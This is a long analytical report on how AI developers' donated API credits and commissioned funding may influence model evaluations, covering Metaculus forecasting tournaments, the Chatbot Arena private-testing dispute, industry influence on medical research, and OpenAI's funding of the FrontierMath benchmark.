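Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to "pay real costs for safety". A prospectus is written for investors, so Anthropic may care more about safety than this one suggests. Anthropic also recorded a $2 billion charge in a single quarter for shares that match employees' charitable donations. That is far more than any plausible spending on research credits, though matching donations also helps a company keep its staff.

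A developer that simply wanted more safety research would attach few conditions, support work that might embarrass it, and let recipients test a rival's models. The safety programmes do have light conditions. But their credits work only on the donor's own models, and their awards are smaller than those for scientists. Credits cost so little that a developer concerned mainly with safety could easily afford to give larger awards.

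The most useful evidence of a developer's motives would be whether it keeps supporting evaluators who find serious faults in its models. A developer that wanted information or better safety research should continue, while one that wanted favourable publicity would be tempted to stop. Nobody has published a list of awards, findings and renewals that would allow a comparison. OpenAI and Anthropic have both supported more than one Metaculus tournament, but a forecasting contest is unlikely to embarrass a developer as badly as a dangerous flaw in its model would. Most applicants to the standing programmes fail, so a researcher who lost support after a critical paper could not easily tell whether the paper was the reason.

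### The benign and the commercial case

The strongest argument for a benign motive is that the developers ask for so little in return. OpenAI and Anthropic give safety researchers credits without requiring a favourable report or reserving a right to block a bad one. Some recipients will publish faults that customers and regulators can read about. The companies could have spent the same staff time on applicants who were more likely to become large customers. Because the tokens cost so little, a few employees who care about safety could probably get a programme approved without showing that it makes money.

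The most important commercial fact is that developers give credits rather than cash. At a marginal cost of 30% of face value, $80,000 in credits costs a developer $24,000. Unlike a $24,000 cash grant, the credits tie the evaluator to the developer's products, and the developer can announce the larger figure. The developer also decides who receives credits and whether they get more, and the largest offers go to people who may bring in business.

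The evidence for a commercial motive is stronger for the science and academic programmes, where the terms and the choice of recipients both suggest that developers are seeking future customers. The stated motives are more believable for the safety programmes, because a company that wanted only sales or praise would have designed them differently. The choice of credits over cash is weak evidence either way, because a sincere donor would also see that each dollar it spends on credits provides more than three dollars of testing. One gift can have several motives. Tokens for METR could help a developer find a fault, give it an outside result to cite in a system card, and support research that its employees believe in.

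### Why rivals give to the same project

OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and both gave credits to Metaculus. Suppose each company is deciding whether to offer 50 entrants $500 in credits each. If providing the credits costs 30% of their face value, the offer would cost the company $7,500. If only OpenAI gives, entrants without a budget will mostly build on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI will be recognized for any that do well. Anthropic can counter this by spending $7,500 on the same offer. If being well represented is worth more than that to each company, both will give. They may then end up with about the same share of entrants as if neither had given, but in a larger contest that attracts more attention.

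Competing developers can also give credits to the same safety evaluator without paying to test each other's models, because each developer's credits cover only its own. But all developers can benefit from the methods the evaluator publishes, including those that gave nothing.

A developer that gives nothing saves a small amount of money and keeps its machines free for customers. If its model is weak, it may also avoid an unflattering comparison. But evaluators may leave out its best model or test it less thoroughly. Kapoor and colleagues skipped $20,000 of Claude Opus 4.1 runs, which would have cost Anthropic about $6,000 if its marginal cost was 30% of the price, though the researchers may never have asked for credits.

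The companies with the most expensive models have the most to gain from giving credits. Evaluators with enough money can test a public model without credits, and those on a small budget can still afford a cheap one such as DeepSeek V4-Pro.

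## What have credits done in forecasting competitions?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both donated credits for tournaments run by Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. These donations can help people enter and affect which models they use, but donors have almost no influence over the correct answers, which depend on real-world events.

### The donations

Metaculus began its AI forecasting series in 2024 with four quarterly tournaments, each with $30,000 in prizes. The first was already under way when Metaculus announced the donated credits on 17 July, so there is no full tournament without credits to compare with the later ones.

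In the last quarter of 2024, Metaculus (2024) initially offered each successful applicant $100 to $500 in API credits, and more to those who used them well. It aimed to review requests for credits within one business day. Entrants sent their model queries to Metaculus, which counted the tokens, forwarded the queries to OpenAI or Anthropic and returned the replies. Each allowance covered a particular developer and model, because some models cost much more than others.

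These grants covered little model use per question. The early 2025 tournament had 424 questions, so a $100 grant would have paid for 24 cents of model use per question and a $500 grant for $1.18. At $10 per million tokens, the $100 grant buys about 24,000 tokens per question. A bot that asks its model five times per question would have fewer than 5,000 tokens for each call, including any news articles it gives the model.

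The $58,000 prize pool in spring 2026 probably consisted of $50,000 for the main tournament and $1,000 for each of eight fortnightly contests called MiniBench. In *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting*, Metaculus offered entrants free news searches from AskNews, a search company, as well as model credits. Google joined OpenAI and Anthropic as a donor for the summer 2026 season. When it announced that season, Metaculus warned that it would probably ask entrants to use fewer OpenAI credits, which had run out faster than the others.

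### How a tournament works

The main tournament takes place three times a year and has 300 to 500 questions. Metaculus writes some of them for the tournament and takes others from its public site. Depending on the question, entrants forecast the probability of a yes, probabilities across several options, or a number. One question in spring 2026 was about the average price of regular petrol in the United States in April. The answer, from government figures released later, was $4.103 a gallon.

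Metaculus releases a question to the bots every two hours, day and night, and closes it after an hour and a half. The rules in Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* forbid human help with individual forecasts and require a comment explaining each one, but owners may improve their bots during the season. Metaculus scores the forecasts once the outcome is known. It annuls faulty questions, including 30 of 327 in spring 2026.

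Each bot's score on a question depends on how the other bots did:

score = 100 × ln(p / g)

Here p is the probability the bot gave to what actually happened, and g is the geometric mean of the probabilities the other bots gave it. A bot with a p of 60% and a g of 50% gets about 18 points. The scores on a question add up to zero, so a bot can gain points only if others lose them. Metaculus ranks bots by their total for the season, which rewards those that answer more questions.

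For the comparison with people, ten professional forecasters answer about 100 of the same questions. Metaculus chooses them for their past accuracy and for how clearly they explain their reasoning. In spring 2026 they had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, while the bots forecast in the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' answers. Metaculus forms a team from the ten bots that did best on the remaining questions, so a bot can't get into the team through luck on the shared ones. It then combines the forecasts within each team, usually by taking the median, and compares the two:

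head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

Both probabilities are again for the outcome that occurred. Suppose the bots give an event a 60% chance and the professionals give it 75%. The bots score −22 if the event happens and +47 if it doesn't, because they gave a 40% chance to it not happening and the professionals gave 25%.

Metaculus also enters its own template bots, which cannot win prizes. It ran 65 of them in spring 2026, according to its *FutureEval Spring Results*. They generally search for news, put the findings into a prompt of about 30 lines, ask the model five times and combine the answers. Most differ only in the model, so Metaculus can use them to compare models, although the prompt may suit some models better than others. Metaculus can also use them to measure how much an entrant's extra engineering adds, and beginners can copy the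 code.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

The bots were well behind the professionals until the middle of 2025 and were almost level with them in 2026. The bot counts in the table include the template bots.

| Season | Bots | Bot team's average score against professionals | Professionals ahead by a statistically significant margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | 55 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October to December 2024 | 44 | −8.9 | No |
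| January to March 2025 | 45 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April to June 2025 | 96 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | 173 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | 274 | −0.26 | No |

On yes-or-no questions, an average score of −20 means the bots typically assigned the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did. At −1.25, the figure is about 99%.

In early 2025, Wilson and Bash found that each of the ten professionals beat every bot. The 95% confidence interval for the bot team's score ran from −28.3 to −7.0, so the professionals were clearly ahead, though by an uncertain margin. Bots did especially badly on multiple-choice questions, which Metaculus had just introduced.

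The spring 2026 tournament had 297 scored questions and 111 bots that Metaculus did not run. The professionals did better on 64% of the shared questions, but the bots often won by larger margins, so the average scores were close. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, but by the summer only four did (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The professional team's lead of 0.26 points per question could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.935).

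Credits alone don't explain this improvement well, since entrants could already get them in 2024. Better models probably explain much more of it. Metaculus kept entering a template bot that used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with only small changes to its prompt. The bot fell from 4th of 55 in the first season to 82nd of 96 in mid-2025, as other bots moved to newer models.

Engineering has mattered too. The best template bot came first in early 2025, second in the following quarter and only 18th in spring 2026. *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey* (grace_mclain, 2026), a summary of a survey of 39 bot makers from autumn 2025, concluded that a bot's design makes a much larger difference when everyone is using frontier models. By giving more entrants access to those models, credits could make the results depend more on design and less on who can afford the best model.

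The contest has also attracted more people. It had 34 bot makers in early 2025, and more than three times that number of outside bots competed in spring 2026. Hobbyists built seven of the top ten bots that spring, including two of the top three. This is consistent with credits having made entry cheaper, but the prizes had also grown, and Metaculus had published a template and a 30-minute tutorial. Some of the hobbyists may have paid for everything themselves.

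### Did the winners use donated credits?

Surveys of bot makers do not show what effect credits have had. Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* analysed answers from 48 makers with bots in the spring 2026 main tournament. It covers the models they used, the number of model calls, the cost per question and the hours of work, among other details, but not who paid for the tokens. Winners were overrepresented because they had to answer to receive their prizes. They made up 62% of the sample, compared with 28% of all the bot makers who took part in the tournament.

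The ten highest-placed survey respondents all used GPT-5.2 or a later OpenAI model in their final forecasts, and nine of them used GPT-5.4. Of the 33 features tested, using GPT-5.4 had the strongest correlation with accuracy, at 0.42, though it was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Using a Claude Opus model had a correlation of about zero. Anthropic had also donated credits, so a donation was evidently not enough to give a developer's best models an advantage. OpenAI may have donated more, but one of its models, GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort, also came first among the template bots, for which cost was not a constraint.

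The clearest evidence about cost comes from the early 2025 tournament, where most entrants avoided OpenAI's o1 because it was expensive, and Metaculus' own bot using o1 won. On yes-or-no questions alone, the o1 bot lost its lead to the entrants, so the model doesn't fully explain its win. Wilson and Bash could not tell how much better a well-designed bot using o1 would have done, because so few people had built one. ManticAI, the startup with the best outside bot, used o3-mini partly for its lower price and its speed.

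Much the same happened in the next quarter with o3, a newer OpenAI model. Metaculus reported that few people who applied for credits asked for o3, because of its cost at the time. Metaculus's own o3 bot came second of 96. Yet the 19 prize winners in that season's survey used o3 more often than any other model. Some of them had probably paid for it themselves, or obtained it after the first round of requests. One entrant wrote that running o3 several times had helped "until it ran out of credits", but did not say who had provided them.

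Price still mattered to entrants who received credits, because those with a fixed allowance had to choose between a few calls to an expensive model and many calls to a cheap one.

Metaculus could probably learn much more from its own records, at least for the seasons in which entrants' requests passed through its server. If it matched each bot's final score with the credits its owner asked for, received and spent on each model, it could count how many entrants and winners used donated tokens. A question about private spending in the next survey would show how much entrants spent beyond the credits.

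Even then, comparing recipients with other entrants could be misleading, because Metaculus offered larger grants to people who had used the first grant well, and they might have won anyway. A lottery would avoid this problem. If 100 suitable applicants wanted an extra $500 and Metaculus could fund only 50, it could choose the 50 at random and compare the two groups' scores at the end of the season. If the bots' average scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin of error for the difference between the groups would be about 4 points. That would be enough to detect a large effect of credits, but detecting a small one would take several seasons.

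### What a donor can influence

When a developer pays some of the bills, the main advantage of forecasting contests over fixed tests is that the developer cannot control the answers or see them in advance. OpenAI cannot change the price of petrol to make GPT-5.4 look accurate. It also cannot train a model on the answers, as it could with a leaked benchmark, because they do not exist yet.

Small exceptions include two spring 2026 questions, on whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March and whether Anthropic would be a "designated supply chain risk" on 1 May. OpenAI had a good deal of control over the first outcome. But every bot faces the same outcome, so OpenAI would gain only if bots using its models were more likely than other bots to predict it, and one question among 297 can have little effect on the final ranking.

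Metaculus has more influence over the test than the donors do. It chooses the questions, decides which ones to annul, gives less weight to some questions whose outcomes are likely to be related, and writes the prompt for the template bots. An organiser could in theory use those powers to favour a donor. For the mid-2025 tournament, however, Metaculus published the forecasts, scores and analysis code, so an outsider could repeat the calculations and look for signs of favouritism.

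A donor can influence who enters. It can also influence what they build, because entrants without a budget tend to use free models. The donors named in spring 2026 did not include Google, DeepSeek or xAI. Metaculus partly makes up for this by also entering template bots that use non-donors' models. That season, a DeepSeek bot came fifth among the template bots and one using xAI's Grok came sixth, both with confidence intervals that overlapped the leader's.

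Entrants with money can also mix models from many companies. GreeneiBot2, the winner in spring 2026, used both OpenAI directly and OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models from different developers. The best open-source bot, in 11th place, combined several frontier models and included Grok because Grok's errors tended to differ from the other models' errors. A bot maker who relied only on credits from OpenAI and Anthropic could not have copied that design.

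Free searches may have encouraged entrants to use AskNews. In mid-2025, 11 of the 19 surveyed winners used it, although versions of its rival Perplexity together had nearly as many mentions. The template bots also used AskNews, and entrants may have copied them. Metaculus found no clear gain in accuracy from using AskNews, either in mid-2025 or in spring 2026.

Credits also affect how much computing a bot can use for each forecast. In spring 2026 Metaculus ran eight models at both standard and higher reasoning effort, and all eight scored higher with more effort. The difference was large for GPT-5.1, which scored 11.3 points at higher effort and 4.6 at standard. But the eight comparisons were not independent, because they used the same questions, and in mid-2025 o3 had done worse with high effort than without it. Among the bots in the spring survey, the correlation between cost per question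 and accuracy was only 0.17, which could be chance. More tokens probably help somewhat, but a badly designed bot can waste them. In early 2025, one entrant's GPT-4o bot scored 11 points more per question than the template bot using the same model.

Because scores are relative, credits that improve some entrants' forecasts lower the scores of the rest. Suppose 100 bots would all have given the correct outcome a 50% chance, but credits allow 50 of them to do more research and raise this to 55%. Each bot with credits now scores about +5, and each bot without them scores about −5, even though its forecasts have not changed. The top ten bots in spring 2026 averaged between 13 and 19 points, so a 10-point difference could change who wins a prize. Offering credits to everyone, as Metaculus tries to do, reduces this problem, but it remains if the allowances differ or one company's credits run out.

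Credits affect the comparison with professionals differently, because the professionals' forecasts do not depend on the bots' budgets. If credits make the best bots stronger, the gap between bots and people shrinks even if no model has improved. The result is still a fair measure of what well-funded bots can do, but it is a less useful guide to what forecasting with AI costs. That matters to anyone considering replacing human forecasters with bots and paying list price for the tokens.

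### Who pays for other forecasting benchmarks?

Organisers can also measure AI forecasting by running the models themselves. Metaculus' *FutureEval* describes a leaderboard, alongside the tournaments, for which major models answer most of the platform's open questions using a fixed prompt. An entrant's budget cannot affect that ranking, but the organiser needs enough tokens to run every model on the list, so a donor could still make some models easier to include than others.

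ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, also scores AI systems on events that have not happened yet. Its human benchmark comes from superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. The Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that the best AI systems had probably caught up with them. At least some of the leading entries combined commercial models with specially trained ones, so someone had to pay for tokens. It is unclear whether developers donate any of the tokens for ForecastBench's model runs or the Institute and the teams that submit systems pay for them all, so ForecastBench can't yet serve as an example of a forecasting benchmark that works without credits.

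Both projects also need the time of expert human forecasters, which credits cannot pay for. Metaculus had professionals answer new questions in spring and summer 2026. The Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has since relied on a statistical extrapolation, which it says becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round for autumn 2026.

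## Can free credits change which tasks and models are measured?

Credits can affect which tasks an evaluator sets and which models it runs, even if the developer attaches no conditions, because they make some tests free and leave others at full price.

### A budget with and without credits

Suppose an evaluator has $9,000 to compare models A, B and C, each from a different developer. A short test costs $2,000 per model and a long test $10,000. Without credits, the evaluator can give all three models the short test for $6,000 but cannot afford the long test for any of them.

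Now suppose the developers of A and B each donate $12,000 in credits, enough to run both tests on their own model. The evaluator spends $2,000 of its cash on the short test of C and has $7,000 left, $3,000 too little for the long test of C.

| Support | Models in the short test | Models in the long test |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, B and C | None |
| $12,000 in credits from each of A's and B's developers | A, B and C | A and B |
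| $24,000 in cash | A, B and C | Any two |

The credits add two results to the evaluator's original three. But C is missing from the long-test ranking, so a reader who sees A at the top may assume that A is the best of the three models at long tasks, when C might have beaten it.

This omission matters more as models improve. If A, B and C all score above 95% on the short test, nearly all the useful comparison comes from the long test, which wasn't run on C.

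Being left out can help C's developer. If the long test measures a dangerous ability, A and B are scrutinized for it, while C's developer avoids that scrutiny by giving no credits.

If the evaluator received $24,000 in cash instead of credits, it could still afford only five tests, but it could choose which two models to give the long test.

The result also depends on prices. The credits free $4,000 for C that the evaluator would have spent on short tests of A and B. If the long test cost $7,000, the evaluator could just afford to run it on C, and C would be in the ranking because its competitors had donated credits. Even at $10,000, the evaluator could give C 70% of the usual number of runs, with a margin of error about 20% wider. An evaluator with no cash would have to leave C out of both tests.

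The closest real case is the agent leaderboard by Kapoor and colleagues, who had OpenAI credits and left Claude Opus 4.1 out of one benchmark because of its price. The credits may not have caused the omission, since without them the team would have had even less money for Claude. LMArena (2025), the company behind a popular ranking of chatbots, also gave cost as a reason for not testing every model, and called its way of choosing models "rather ad-hoc". Part of the difficulty was collecting enough human votes on each model, which credits can't pay for.

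### Other ways credits could shape a test

Credits also lower the cost of some kinds of task more than others. Suppose an evaluator can run either an automated test that uses $5,000 of tokens or a study that pays human participants $5,000. Credits make the test free, but the study still costs $5,000. The evaluator may then run only the test, which measures what a model can do alone, and never learn how much the model helps a beginner.

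Developers can influence which subjects are studied by choosing which applications to accept. Suppose a developer receives 50 proposals on how well its model does science and 50 on whether it misleads users. If it accepts 20% of the first group and 10% of the second, it will support ten projects on science and five on misleading answers. All 15 papers may be honest, but readers will see twice as many on science. Anthropic, for example, limits its main research credits to safety. Many people would welcome that preference, but outsiders can't tell how it affects the field because they don't see the rejected proposals.

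API credits could draw researchers towards the tests that an API allows, because those tests become free. Through an API, a tester can't inspect the calculations inside a model, often can't read its full reasoning, and can't freely retrain it to see whether its safety training wears off. Usage policies discourage other tests, such as attempts to jailbreak a model. Credits don't create these limits, since paying customers face them too. Researchers can avoid the API's limits by using open-weight models, but they then need hardware that API credits can't buy.

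Even when every model gets the same tasks, the evaluator may allow more tokens or attempts for the models it can run free. Going by AISI's cyber tests, giving model A 50 million tokens per task and an equally capable model C only 2.5 million could make A seem able to complete tasks seven times as long. Extra attempts can also inflate a model's score. A model that solves a task 30% of the time will solve it at least once in five independent attempts 83% of the time, so a best-of-five score is not comparable with a single-attempt score. An evaluator can avoid both problems by setting the same limits for every model, but those limits can then be no higher than it can afford for the model with the least funding.

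Developers can also affect elicitation directly. In April 2026, the rules of the same chatbot ranking let developers choose the system prompt, the standing instructions their models received during the test (Arena, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, 2026). The current rules no longer mention this option.

Free credits could also influence the choice of grader. Many evaluators use one AI model to grade the answers of others, and an evaluator with free use of a model has a reason to pick it. An experiment in ICLR Blogposts' *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* suggests that this choice can change the result. The post trained one model on answers from GPT-4o and another on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then had GPT-4o and Claude compare the two models' replies to about 800 questions. Claude preferred the Claude-trained model 61% of the time, while GPT-4o preferred that model 49% of the time.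 The post is about companies that both sell training data and rank models, but an evaluator that used a donated model as its only grader could introduce the same bias.

Finally, evaluators who hope for another grant may choose subjects they expect the donor to like. This would be very hard to detect, since nobody has to ask for anything or write anything down. *The 'snowball effect'*, a study of scientists who took alcohol-industry money early in their careers, found little research on how scientists decide whether to seek company funding, even for closely studied industries such as tobacco.

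All these effects are plausible inferences from prices and incentives, but nobody has measured how much API credits contribute to any of them.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute about developers' influence on a ranking concerns Chatbot Arena, which later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor to the site types a prompt, receives replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from pairwise contests. It gives each model i a strength πᵢ, so that

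P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Arena converts these strengths into points. Ignoring ties, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests, and one that leads by 11 points should win about 52%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 243 models from 42 developers, using records of about 2 million contests. Unreleased models appear on Arena under code names, so the researchers also collected 5,800 contests in early 2025 and asked the unnamed models which developer had made them. The answers were usually consistent, but some may have been wrong. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, a developer that competes on Arena. The team began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its competitors.

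"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 study of Chatbot Arena, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the main site before releasing Llama 4, and Google had tested ten. It found none from academic laboratories. A developer could withdraw its weaker variants and publish only the best score, which tends to be too high because the best of several uncertain scores is usually partly due to luck. To check this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

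Singh and colleagues also found that developers received very unequal amounts of data. They estimated that OpenAI's models had received 20.4% of the site's data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of contests, while the highest figure for Reka, a smaller developer, was 3.3%. The site had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

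Arena data can help a developer improve its Arena score. The researchers trained three copies of a small model with different shares of Arena data and compared each with a Llama model on 500 difficult prompts from Arena. Raising the share from zero to 70% raised the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. The copy with 70% Arena data scored slightly lower than the copy with none on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge (65.9% against 66.5%), so the Arena data had not made the model better in general.

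Arena disputed much of this. It said that any developer could test as many private variants as the site had room for, that the policy had been public since March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. It noted that the training experiment had used an AI judge and a fixed set of prompts instead of the site's voters. It also put the share of open models at 40.9% and attributed a figure of 8.8% to the study. These figures differ mostly because of definitions, since the study's shares for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%.

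The two sides disagreed most about how much private testing raises a score. Arena said that the scores of the two identical copies were within the margin of error. It calculated that a developer who tested 50 variants would gain only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would shrink to zero as new votes came in. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing and reported a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants in one part of their paper and about 100 points from ten variants in another. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on an earlier version of the simulation, Arena objected that the result depended on how much variation in scores the researchers had assumed.

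The arithmetic supports that objection. If the variants' scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of s, the best of 20 will be about 1.9s above the average and the best of 50 about 2.2s above it. Arena simulated identical submissions, whose scores differ only by luck in the voting, and the 11-point gain it found implies an s of about 5. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies an s of about 27, which is possible only if some variants are really better on Arena than others.

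Arena sees the larger kind of gain as legitimate because the site has helped the developer find its best model. Singh and colleagues argue that the developer may have found only the variant that suits Arena's voters. Meta's Llama 4 entry supports their concern. Arena described the entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the version Meta had released publicly.

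Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer that wants a score published before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Arena removes a model if the two differ or if the developer withdraws access within 30 days. It marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Public models now usually have an equal chance of appearing. Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every private variant's score and to set a firm limit on the number of variants, for example three at a time. Arena still allows several private variants and gives the results only to the developer.

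Only part of this dispute concerns the model access that developers give Arena. The private variants existed only on the developers' own systems, so the developers decided whether Arena could test them, how many to offer and when to withdraw them. Developers that served their own models also saw every prompt Arena sent to those models, while a developer whose model another company hosted could request only 20% of the data. Evaluators that use a developer's API likewise depend on the developer for access and show it their test questions, whether they pay or use donated credits.

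Arena decided how often models appeared, which ones to retire and whether developers could keep scores private. It also appears to pay for most of its model use, since it covers the cost of visitors' conversations at ordinary corporate discounts, according to Summify's summary of an interview with its chief executive. The dispute is therefore good evidence that unequal access can affect a ranking, but not of what free credits do. Arena also has a much larger commercial interest now. It sells evaluations, and its revenue reached an annual rate of $100 million by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

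### Company funding in medicine and other fields

Researchers have studied how company money affects the choice of research topics for much longer in health than in AI. In 2018, Alice Fabbri of the University of Sydney and colleagues published a scoping review, which maps the research on a question without combining it into a single estimate. They searched three databases for research published up to September 2017, asked experts for more, and included 36 studies.

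Nineteen of the studies compared research topics across different sponsors and showed that companies tend to favour topics that can lead to products. For example, according to Fabbri's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (Medical Xpress, 2018), medical companies tend to fund research on drugs and devices, and food companies tend to fund research on single nutrients, which they can add to a product and advertise, instead of on whole diets. Another seven studies used internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries, which described plans to promote research that would support the companies' policy positions or protect them from lawsuits. The last ten asked researchers about their experiences. Company funding was associated with a move towards applied work with commercial uses. Researchers disagreed about whether companies should have a say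 in research topics, and those who accepted company money tended to be more in favour of it.

Fabbri and colleagues also studied projects that food companies funded. About 40% were on physical activity and 10% on highly processed food, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. Only Coca-Cola and a research centre belonging to the chocolate maker Mars had published enough detail to be included, so the figures may not apply to the whole industry.

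Lisa Bero, who also worked on the review, described an example in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). Five tobacco companies funded an indoor air research centre. Its peer-reviewed projects covered subjects such as carpet fumes and the effect of office plants, but none dealt with second-hand smoke. Bero calls this "distracting research" because it can be sound and still draw attention away from the harm the sponsor's product does.

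Sponsors also influence which products researchers compare. A 2006 overview of clinical trials found that most company-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. Few compared it with a competitor's drug. The long-test ranking similarly omits C, but the evaluator in that example can't afford the comparison, whereas a drug company can design a trial to avoid it.

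The 19 comparisons of research subjects can't show whether company money changed researchers' plans or went to people who already wanted to study those subjects. Interviews may miss outside influences that researchers don't notice. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on* makes this criticism and adds that earlier studies disagreed about whether ties to industry skew university research at all. The internal documents are better evidence of what companies intended, but many became public only because of lawsuits, so they may over-represent the industries that behaved worst.

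Drug companies also have more control over the research they fund than AI developers have over the use of credits. Bero's team surveyed lead academic investigators on company-funded drug trials, and 92% said the sponsor had helped design the study. The public credit programmes give developers no such role. A drug company may also pay for an entire trial, while a $1,000 credit covers only a small part of most evaluations.

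Anthropic offers larger awards to scientists than to safety researchers, which fits the review's finding that companies put more money into research with commercial uses. This difference is much weaker evidence that a $1,000 award will change which test a safety researcher chooses.

### Do credits narrow testing or widen it?

Developers rarely tie credits to particular tasks. OpenAI does not tell recipients of a $1,000 award which benchmark to run, and they can spend it looking for faults in OpenAI's models. A developer therefore has little chance to steer an accepted project towards tests its models do well on, unless it commissions its own benchmark, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath.

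Without credits, prices also bias which tasks and models are measured. An evaluator with little money will choose cheap models and short tests, and may never test the most capable models at length. In the budget example, an evaluator without credits doesn't run the long test on any model. By this argument, credits correct some of that bias.

The argument is convincing for someone who wants to know what model A can do, because the long test of A is useful whether or not evaluators also run it on C. It is less convincing for someone choosing between the three models, who needs comparable results for all of them. When only some developers give credits, evaluators can therefore learn more about individual models and still produce a misleading ranking.

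Evaluators could provide some evidence on this by publishing how many tokens they used for each model and who paid for them. Readers could then check whether donors' models got longer runs or more attempts. But these figures would not show what the evaluators would have done without the credits. Dave and colleagues point out that this makes an evaluator's independence hard to study.

A funder could get a clearer answer with an experiment. It could ask 150 evaluators to register the tasks, models and number of runs they planned, then randomly assign them to three groups of 50. Each evaluator in the first group would receive $10,000 in credits from a single developer, each in the second would receive $10,000 in cash, and those in the third would receive nothing. The cash would cost $500,000, less than the compute grant that Epoch AI received in July 2026.

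After a year, the funder would count how many models from other developers each evaluator had tested, and how thoroughly. If the standard deviation within each group were 1.5 models, the margin of error for the difference between two groups would be about 0.6 models. Credits would be narrowing what gets measured if evaluators who received them tested clearly fewer competing models than those who received nothing, or more often dropped planned tests that might embarrass the donor. Credits would be widening it if those evaluators tested at least as many competing models just as thoroughly and kept to their planned tasks. The cash group would show how many more competing models evaluators would test if they could spend the same amount with any developer.

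## What happened when OpenAI paid for FrontierMath?

In 2024 OpenAI paid Epoch AI, in money rather than credits, to write FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. In return, OpenAI got ownership of the problems, access to most of the solutions and a say over when Epoch AI could name OpenAI as the funder. Standard research credits give a developer none of these rights, so the case helps separate the effects of funding from those of the conditions attached to it.

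### From the commission to the disclosure

Each FrontierMath problem has a short answer, usually a number or formula, that a program can check. The problems are expensive to write because they require specialists, and more than 60 mathematicians contributed. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for a pilot. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems and provided money and technical advice, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

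Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 with a paper that did not mention OpenAI. Under the contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. Epoch AI asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI announced its o3 model. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%. That day Epoch AI added a sentence to the paper thanking OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark", as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported. Epoch AI did not explain there that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

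Many of the mathematicians had not known that OpenAI was involved. According to a forum post cited by The Decoder, most had expected that the problems would stay private and that only Epoch AI would use them. In January 2025 one of Epoch AI's contractors complained publicly that contributors had not been told about OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said that Epoch AI had a verbal agreement with OpenAI not to train models on the material.

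*‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus, who wanted OpenAI to explain whether it had trained on the problems "directly or indirectly". OpenAI had not yet answered Meyer's question about this. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, said elsewhere that the company had not used any FrontierMath data to guide o3's development. Epoch AI published the main terms of the contract later that month.

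### The contract compared with a credit

The right-hand column of the table covers the published terms of OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard programmes for researchers. Private arrangements may differ.

| | FrontierMath contract | Standard research credit |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the test problems | OpenAI | The developer makes no claim to them |
| Who has the solutions | Epoch AI, and OpenAI for all but 50 problems | The evaluator |
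| Naming the developer as a funder | Only with OpenAI's permission | No restriction |
| Sharing the problems with others | Only with OpenAI's written permission | No restriction |
| Testing rivals' models | Allowed | Allowed, but the credits don't pay for it |
| Publishing the scores | Allowed | Allowed |

The contract therefore left Epoch AI free to publish a bad score for an OpenAI model. It also allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, as long as it did not publicly name the company. OpenAI's demand for secrecy explains why the paper did not name it, but not why many contributors never heard that any AI company was paying. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), its director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote that Epoch AI had told only those who explicitly asked, and called this a mistake.

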